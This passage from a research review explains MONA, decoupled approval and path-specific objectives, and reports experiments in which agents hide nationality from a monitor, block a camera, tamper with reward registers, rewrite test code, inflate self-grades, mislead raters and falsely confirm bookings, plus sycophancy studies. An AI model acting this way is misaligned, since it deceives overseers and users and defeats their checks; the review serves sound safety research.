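To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, so the correct decision stayed the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The ordinary agents had learned to pass the applicant's nationality from the first step to the second in a form the monitor missed. Ordinary training rewarded this because it gave the summary credit for a successful decision, whereas MONA based the summary's reward only on the monitor's rating.

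A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the agents to hide their reasoning. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agents still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. They still advise against including a monitor's score in the reward for full-length reinforcement learning, unless one is willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

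They illustrate the danger with an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A simple scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the plan. Under MONA, training would reinforce disguising the code only if that seemed useful to the overseer, and she would see no reason to prefer disguised code even if she had never thought of a disguise.

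Filan was puzzled that the MONA agents made good decisions, since nothing rewarded them for putting useful facts into the summary. Lindner explained that an application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and that summaries had no length limit, so the agents could repeat nearly everything. He expected worse results with long documents and short summaries. In that case, an overseer could also rate whether the summary included what a decision-maker would need.

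Filan also wondered whether summaries might carry faint traces of nationality by accident. MONA removes the incentive to send a hidden message, but the agent would still have an incentive to learn to use these traces in the second step, because doing so would earn more immediate reward. Lindner guessed that the model or the training had been too weak for this to happen, and said that stronger optimisation might bring it about. One bit of information is also much easier to pass on by accident than a complicated message.

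A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary asked whether an AI overseer might as well choose the actions itself. Rohin Shah, a co-author, pointed out that the agents' true scores rose during MONA training in both experiments, so the agents ended up better than the model they started from. In the loan task, that model was also the monitor. The coding result is less clear because only the agent was told to program badly.

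In a further experiment, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to make the agents collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Blocking the camera

Language-model agents were too hard to train on long tasks at the time, so the team used a small simulated world to study longer plans. In Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and should push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole.

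Suppose the honest plan takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so an agent that plans over the whole episode blocks the camera.

To calculate approval, the researchers first found a policy that does the task as intended. They then rated each action by how much reward this policy would go on to earn. Because the policy pushes only one box into the hole, blocking the camera wastes steps without increasing that reward. The overseer therefore never has to recognise the hack. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped.

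As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards 50 steps, the hack appeared, first in starting positions where it took few moves and eventually in all of them. It appeared at longer horizons when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one. A longer horizon is therefore safe if the easiest hack is complicated, but designers won't usually know how complicated it is.

The team then added random errors to the overseer's ratings. With these noisy ratings and a very short horizon, the agent often failed to do the task. A longer horizon made up for this, because the agent could then take into account that a few more pushes would put the box in the hole. As Lindner recalled, a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour with noisy approval. More noise raised the lower end of this range, because the agent needed more foresight to do better than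 its overseer. The upper end stayed the same because the length of the hack didn't change. Agents trained without approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

Lindner said that noise did far less harm than he had expected. Filan objected, much as Ngo had in 2020, that people's mistakes aren't random, and Lindner agreed that random noise is fairly benign. He expected a systematic bias towards the first moves of a hack to be uncommon, partly because he hoped people would correct their biases once someone pointed them out. He considered the question open, though.

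The researchers also trained neural networks on this task with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training led to the hack and MONA led to the intended behaviour. They then started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the hack about as fast as a new agent learned the task. Besides changing incentives, MONA changes what an agent tries during training, so new agents might avoid the hack simply because they never discover it. This agent was already using the hack, so the changed incentives must have made it stop.

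### Where the approval comes from

The researchers could use an ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox because they already had a policy that solved the task. A real overseer has to get her ratings some other way, and Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly in order from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves if the action would help | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
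| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | She may misjudge the action |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
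| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| She lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates what ordinary training would | This is ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases. It is easier for the overseer than the first, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced. From the fourth row on, approval depends on what happens after the action, so the agent regains some of the incentives that MONA removed.

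This is why cheating came back on the loan task when the team based approval on the score of a frozen model's decision. The idea is related to decoupled approval, a method for agents that can tamper with their own feedback. The agent no longer gained by cooperating with its own later self, but the frozen model's decision still depended on the agent's summary. A summary that led to the decision matching the applicant's nationality got a higher score, so the agent learned to write such summaries. They earned approval for that result, even though no overseer had judged the summaries themselves to be good.

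This result showed that an agent can exploit a frozen model, so the ordinary agents in the original loan experiment might have needed only one step to cheat. To check, the researchers gave those agents' summaries to a frozen model at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model decided nearly as well as the agents did, so the two steps needed little coordination. Later, the agents did much better with their own summaries than the frozen model did, because they had moved on to a hack that required both steps.

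### A learned overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn from examples. He started from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, in which the agent trained in the ordinary way hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures summarise the original runs, so they confirm the reported results but don't replicate them.

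Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended run, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed nearly all the rest of the time.

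That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's configurations had only one run. We shouldn't expect an agent that has barely learned to push a box to have learned to block a camera first. Heath acknowledges that the overseer may have been too weak to teach anything, and that longer training could lead to competence or bring back the hack. The classifiers had also learned from labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for overseers who can't recognise a hack. So the result shows that Heath's code works and that a learned overseer can be much less useful than an ideal one, but it is little evidence of whether a learned overseer would be safe.

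### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Filan generalised Richard Ngo's example of the novel containing propaganda. He worried that an overseer who judges a step by imagining the future may imagine a good result without noticing how it comes about. In his example, an AI system sets up a company with an unusual structure. The overseer approves because she correctly predicts that the company will make money, but she doesn't realise that it will do so by disreputable means.

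Suppose the shop's assistant proposes a new menu for the website, which happens to bury the complaints link. There are three ways this could go:

- The owner has no idea what the menu will do to complaints. She sees no great benefit in it, and training doesn't reinforce it.
- She foresees that complaints will fall because nobody can find the link. She disapproves.
- She has a good forecast that complaints will fall by half, but it doesn't explain why. She approves, and training teaches the assistant to bury links.

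In the last case, better forecasting can make the overseer less safe. If she goes from knowing nothing to knowing the result, she starts approving of hacks, and she stops only when she also understands how the result would come about. Prediction markets are an obvious risk because traders earn money by predicting the result and don't have to explain it.

Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought the middle case was less likely than the other two. Apart from prediction markets, he found it hard to think of a realistic overseer who could predict the future very well without seeing how it would come about. He also distinguished between what would earn the highest approval and what an agent is likely to learn. A plan that fools the overseer might score best, but the agent would have to learn it through small improvements, each of which must already look good to her.

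Filan replied that small improvements might be enough. He imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy. She predicts that she will like it, so she approves now, and training nudges the system towards stronger versions. Lindner did not dispute the logic, but answered that her forecast had let the future reward influence her present approval, which designers have to prevent.

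In Filan's other example, which is harder to dismiss, the agent might hand a task to some other *optimiser*, such as a computer program, a company or a person. The overseer can check that the instructions are right and that the optimiser is competent, so she has good reason to expect success, but she may have no idea how the optimiser will achieve it. Filan pointed out that a ban on creating optimisers could rule out even asking a friend for help. Lindner said that an overseer who approves in such a case is again judging by the outcome, only earlier, and that he had no general solution.

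The middle case may be more common than Lindner suggested, because people regularly delegate this way. A manager who hires a contractor with a good record usually knows what result she will get but not how the contractor will produce it. The safest method in the table would protect her by requiring her to see how she could finish the job herself, but it would also rule out a lot of useful delegation.

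### Chatbots and longer tasks

Lindner described the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings as "kind of MONA already", because it improves one reply at a time. MONA extends this to agents that act many times, and explicitly bans using outcomes to produce the ratings. It can also combine approval with rewards from the environment, such as whether a program runs, and look a limited number of steps ahead. Because both methods rely on ratings, the biases of people who rate chatbots are a problem for MONA too. Lindner hoped that research on these biases would show which mistakes matter.

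Lindner suggested letting an agent work on a research task for an hour and rating its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. The overseer must also be able to judge a step of that length, so better tools for overseers would allow longer steps.

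A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary asked how this would work for an agent that uses a computer, and worried that it would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah thought such an agent might be somewhat inefficient but not useless. If the agent is supposed to book a table, an inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu". But she can see what the agent has done so far, so she should then approve of going back and clicking on "Book". Shah would also let her see the immediate result of each action, and let one step include perhaps 100 clicks. He didn't predict how well this agent would perform compared with one trained on outcomes.

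Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle this. Lindner said he most wanted to see realistic tests as a follow-up, and he expected them to be easier than when the project began because language-model agents and the methods for training them had improved. But Shah wrote that the core team had moved on. Heath's small study appears to be the only later experiment with MONA, and it doesn't use a language model or a longer task.

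Developers of long-running agents have mostly done the opposite, training earlier steps on later rewards. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal and learns only from a single reward at the end of each task, which training applies to every earlier step without a discount. To prevent reward hacking, the developers removed exploitable tasks from the training set and adjusted the reward. In *ProCredit* (2026), raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task scores by about 3 to 13 points, depending on model size. With γ at 0.95, the first turn of a successful 50-turn task gets only about 8% of the credit for the final reward, so training favours short solutions even when a task needs a long one. MONA gives that turn no credit for the final reward, so agents trained with it would have to learn from the overseer's approval everything that these agents learn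 from the final reward.

Developers do want feedback on individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that a single reward at the end gives too little information about each step, and that supervising the steps has become a central problem. But most of the methods it covers try to avoid the cost of human ratings. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), for example, uses hindsight to identify which actions in a run were good, including correct actions in runs that failed. This supplies the missing information about each step, but MONA excludes such feedback because an action that set up a successful hack would also look good in hindsight.

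Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, and Shah wrote that there was little serious hacking at the time. The break-ins of 2026, in which agents used long chains of actions to get into real systems, make that advice look dated. Research on the problem is still at an early stage, though. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), for example, leaves multi-turn hacks to future work.

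## When the agent can alter the feedback it receives

Training an agent on approval one step at a time gives it no reason to prepare a trick that benefits it only later, but the agent can still gain by raising the rating of its current step. Suppose the shop's owner enters her ratings in a spreadsheet that the assistant can edit. She rates editing the spreadsheet 0 because it does nothing for her customers. If the edit changes her 0 to a 10 before the training program reads the rating, training reinforces the edit.

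*Tampering* means changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from gaming a reward, where the agent exploits a badly chosen measure but leaves the measuring process alone. The assistant is gaming its reward when it hides the complaints link. It would be tampering if it rewrote the program that counts complaints, or deleted complaints before the program counted them.

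### A model of corrupted feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues distinguished the true reward from the reward the agent observes. A *corruption function*, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. They proved that without limits on the form this corruption can take, no agent can be sure of doing well.

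"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. For every possible world there is another in which all the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, but the robot observes the same numbers. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. In the worst case, any agent falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half as much as the worst possible agent does.

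Designers have to assume some limit on the corruption to avoid this result. It also helps if the agent can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues called this *decoupled* reinforcement learning, because the feedback is about a situation other than the agent's current one.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to other kinds of feedback, such as ratings and demonstrations. At each step the agent takes an action and submits a question. The overseer answers truthfully, but the answer the agent receives may be corrupted, depending on the state its action led to.

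Much of the same DeepMind team then applied the model to approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assumed that corruption adds the same amount to every rating the overseer could give at that moment. If M(s, k) is her true rating of action k in state s, the agent receives

M(s, k) + c(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows the action it actually took, and c is the corruption there. In TAMER and MONA, the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, so that action affects both terms. If tampering makes c large enough, it outweighs any honest rating, even with γ at zero.

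### Taking one action and asking about another

One remedy is to have the overseer rate every action before the agent carries it out, so that no action can corrupt its own rating. But then the agent has to wait for her at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy.
2. Independently, it draws a second action k from the same policy.
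3. It carries out a and asks the overseer about k.
4. Training adjusts the probability of k according to the rating the agent receives.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α × [M(s, k) + c(s′)] × ∇log π(k | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s. The last factor, the *score function*, is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. If k always equaled a, this would be the ordinary policy gradient method with γ = 0.

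The corruption depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k, so its average contribution to the update is the average of c multiplied by the average of the score function. The second average is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings.

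Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The overseer rates useful work 1 and pressing a button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. Suppose a single number θ sets the policy, with higher values making work more likely, and the agent currently chooses each action half the time. Under the usual formula for such a policy, the score function is +½ for work and −½ for the button.

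| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received | Push towards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Button | Button | 10 | −5 |

An agent that always asks about the action it takes sees only the first and last rows. The average push is (0.5 − 5) / 2 = −2.25, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely and the average is (0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5) / 4 = 0.25, the same as it would be without corruption. Individual updates are still up to 22 times as large as this average, so tampering makes learning noisier but no longer misdirects it.

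In simulations of this example, the decoupled agent favoured work more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while the ordinary approval agent never did. In the other five runs, the decoupled agent started with such a strong preference for the button that it hardly ever tried work. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with 10 states and four actions. The decoupled agent earned at least 80% of its approver's return in all of them, compared with 35% for the ordinary approval agent.

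A second version uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. This version needs a correction because the policy changes during training. When the agent favours the button, it both presses the button and asks about it more often, so questions about the button tend to coincide with inflated ratings. The correction makes each update smaller if the agent was likely to ask that question. With the correction, the agent favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, the agent did so in only 15, even though it still drew the two actions separately at each step.

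### Apples and registers

The team tested the method on neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D world with no protected channel for feedback. The agent reads its feedback from a *register*, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. It can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later one.

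In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
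|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidents. Decoupling brought the policy gradient agent down to the same rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from one-step approval alone. The ordinary agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agents without decoupling gathered apples and tampered only when they passed close to a register.

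Uesato and colleagues conclude that one-step training may be enough to prevent tampering if every opportunity to tamper lies far from what the agent normally does. But they expect real agents to choose larger actions, such as giving an instruction to another program, and one such action could set off a sequence of tampering. Today's agents that run commands on a computer already work much like this.

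These figures are averages over only two training runs per agent. Returns differed by less than 1 point between runs, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. Tampering rates generally differed by less than 3 points, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so the approval agents, unlike the ordinary agent, learned from a network that could already get the large apple. The experiment is good evidence about tampering, but it can't show that agents would learn the task this well from human approval.

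The network had no training in recognising tampering. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers used an approver trained to avoid tampering. Even without decoupling, approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes, compared with 68% for agents given ordinary training. Decoupling seems to matter most when the overseer doesn't recognise tampering.

The team also tried penalising tampering directly, using a detector that had worked well on earlier agents, but the agent eventually found ways to tamper that the detector missed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) points out more generally that penalties work only for tampering that people can detect, and that some effects, such as a change in users' preferences, are hard to observe.

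### What the proof leaves out

The proof requires the corruption to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button adds 10 to ratings of button-pressing and leaves ratings of work alone. If the agent presses it with probability q, the average rating is 10q for the button and 1 for work. An agent that starts with q below 0.1 would therefore learn to stop pressing the button, while one that starts above 0.1 would learn to press it all the time. They suspect that decoupling might still be safe when such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

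Tampering that replaces every rating with a 10 also breaks the assumption but does less damage. Identical ratings favour neither action, although the agent stops learning if it makes the change permanent. Persuading the overseer could be worse, because she might come to approve of whatever persuaded her.

The overseer must also know the environment well enough for the action she rates highest to be the best one in the long run. Decoupling makes this harder because she has to judge actions the agent may never take, without seeing what follows. The simulated approver did this for roughly 100 million steps, which would take a person more than three years at one rating per second without breaks. Like the theorem about MONA, the proof covers only what training encourages, and a trained network may behave differently.

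### Effects that training ignores

Later work treated decoupled approval as one case of a broader idea. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed training an agent on the effects of its actions while leaving out any effect that passes through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs or the machinery that produces rewards. (Farquhar later led the work on MONA.)

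In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The alternative objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there. Pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it isn't trying to keep the world unchanged.

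Decoupled approval fits this description if the feedback process is treated as the delicate part. The agent's action may still change that process, but on average the change doesn't affect which actions training reinforces. MONA instead leaves later rewards out when training each action, but it loses some of this protection if the approval depends on what happens later.

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects are also harmless, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stability*. They say earlier methods, including decoupled approval, relied on this condition without acknowledging it. In a simulation, users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender system showed them. Removing the system's incentive to shape users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without making recommendations noticeably less accurate. The preferences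 still drifted, though, as they did even when a program recommended articles at random.

### Language models that change their own tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) later tested tampering in language models. It gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. Each model could rewrite both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test program. Training rewarded any answer that passed the test, while a hidden check recorded whether the model had solved the puzzle.

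Six of the eight models trained this way learned to solve puzzles instead of cheating. The researchers then started models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. After further reinforcement learning, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its answers, almost always by making the test program accept everything. Its true performance fell as its measured reward rose. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw the same examples and hardly ever cheated.

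The agent can alter the test within a single answer, so setting γ to zero wouldn't remove the incentive to do so. Decoupling wouldn't remove it either if the test program supplied the rating, because each answer includes its own version of the test. A dishonest answer would then raise only its own score, a case the proof doesn't cover. An overseer who read the proposed files before running them would have a better chance of catching the change.

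Penalties worked here, unlike in Unlock Door. Comparing the files before and after catches every forbidden edit, so the model could not cheat undetected. Cheating fell below 20% and true performance kept improving even when a dishonest answer earned some reward, as long as it earned less than a correct one. Removing the dishonest examples at the start worked better still. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another remedy for cheating on the same puzzles, a reward from a network that learns to tell human demonstrations from the model's answers. The paper suggests that once cheating becomes common, the network treats it as a sign of a machine-written answer and gives it less reward.

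Some training methods have a model evaluate its own work, which makes tampering very easy. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) proved that if some action always earns the maximum reward and honest work earns less on average, that action is optimal at every discount rate, including zero. They then trained two small models to grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward on a summarising task, Llama 3.1 8B gave itself about 0.95 out of 1 for summaries that deserved about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, its summaries scored about 0.20.

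When the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, grades on that task exceeded true scores by about 0.55, down from 0.92. Africa and Ting warn that even then, a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

Developers can also keep the evaluation code where the agent can't change it. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents built on two open chat models had to improve machine learning programs, and they changed the evaluation code in about half of the runs. Scoring their work with an untouched outside copy stopped these changes from affecting the result, although runs took about 25–31% longer. Any edit to the evaluation code counted as attempted tampering, so the rate doesn't show how often the agents were trying to cheat.

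A human overseer is harder to isolate from the agent's influence than a program is. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent that moves objects can avoid influencing her more easily than one that has to talk to her. An agent that writes reports for the person who rates them affects her judgement by doing its job.

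## When the overseer approves of the wrong action

Suppose the shop's assistant can't edit the spreadsheet where the owner enters her ratings, and each of its actions is judged separately during training. It will still choose a bad action if she rates that action highest. Choosing the highest-rated action tends to favour overrated ones, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. How much this matters depends on why she overrates them.

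The overseer may approve of a wrong action because she is inattentive. If she skims a reply to a customer and misses a wrong date, she could have caught it with another minute of reading. In other cases she can't tell good from bad. Suppose the assistant could repair an address form in two ways, one of which fails for foreign addresses. She can't program, so she rates both 0.9 however long she looks, and training favours whichever is easier to write. A test or an expert would help her. The assistant's presentation may also sway her. If a confident note full of figures raises her rating of whatever it accompanies, training makes the notes more persuasive, and reading them more carefully may make her judgement worse.

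Christiano conceded a version of this last problem in a later Arbital post. An agent that learns from real people's ratings has an incentive to manipulate the raters. If the agent is approval-directed, this incentive applies only when a person looks at a proposed action, not when the agent carries it out. But he accepted that training would optimise proposals until "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and he noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. Making the ratings hypothetical doesn't obviously help, because an agent that correctly predicts that a proposal would sway its overseer will also predict a high rating.

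### More convincing, no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge it. They could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

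People couldn't rate every answer during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they trained networks to predict human judgements. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training.

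| What training rewarded | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading: predicted judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

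The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, the raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

The reading models had learned to invent convincing statistics, pick helpful fragments from the passage, and defend a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. The programming model wrote tangled code, so raters relied on their tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but raters recognized more easily that it was wrong because its code was clear.

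Training a model for approval might make it more persuasive rather than more accurate. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so they approve of 65.5% of its answers overall. If it learns to argue well enough that raters accept 65% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 77.5%. To gain as much through accuracy alone, it would have to be right about 74% of the time, which is probably harder to learn than arguing better.

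Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models and gave raters little time. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so an overseer who thought for as long as Christiano imagined would have caught many of the errors the raters missed. Automatic detection looked less promising. A method that reads a model's internal activity had spotted bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance in this study.

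### Users who reward bad advice

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about the people who judged them, but chatbot users reveal a good deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they should go back to drugs, and the model learned to tell them so. Others asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. These users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

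In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made 98% of users reward sound advice and only 2% reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But the designers of an approval-directed agent want it to have as much information about its overseer as possible, and that information also lets it find her particular weaknesses.

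The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples to the therapy training, even as much as 75% of the data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful advice. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

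The experiment shows what happens when an AI is trained on bad feedback, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so training one step at a time would not have prevented this failure.

A milder version of this happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

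OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial in which a small number of users compared the versions had both looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no test for flattery, and it decided to trust the users. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

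### Sycophancy in 2026

*Sycophancy* is the usual name for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers use the word for behaviour ranging from agreeing with a false claim to praising too much or withholding criticism. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that this makes results hard to compare. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's opinion, and how often it protects the user's self-image.

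Current models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave people more reasons for the choice they were already leaning towards than against it. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

Anthropic used a stricter standard to study conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved, and speak frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People may want agreement most on these subjects and find the advice hardest to check. The two studies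 are compatible, because a model can favour a user's view slightly in every answer and still disagree openly when it matters.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* explains that the wording of a question also changes the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds that researchers usually have another model score sycophancy without checking whether people would agree with the scores. It cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average, though some changes may have been corrections.

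Researchers know less about how much harm sycophancy does. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm, but this doesn't establish that the messages caused the harm. Williams and colleagues pointed out that models may also pick up some sycophancy from their initial training text, before anyone rates their responses.

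### How far an AI system can sway its reader

The models described so far became persuasive as a by-product of training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well frontier models persuade when told to. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another test, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

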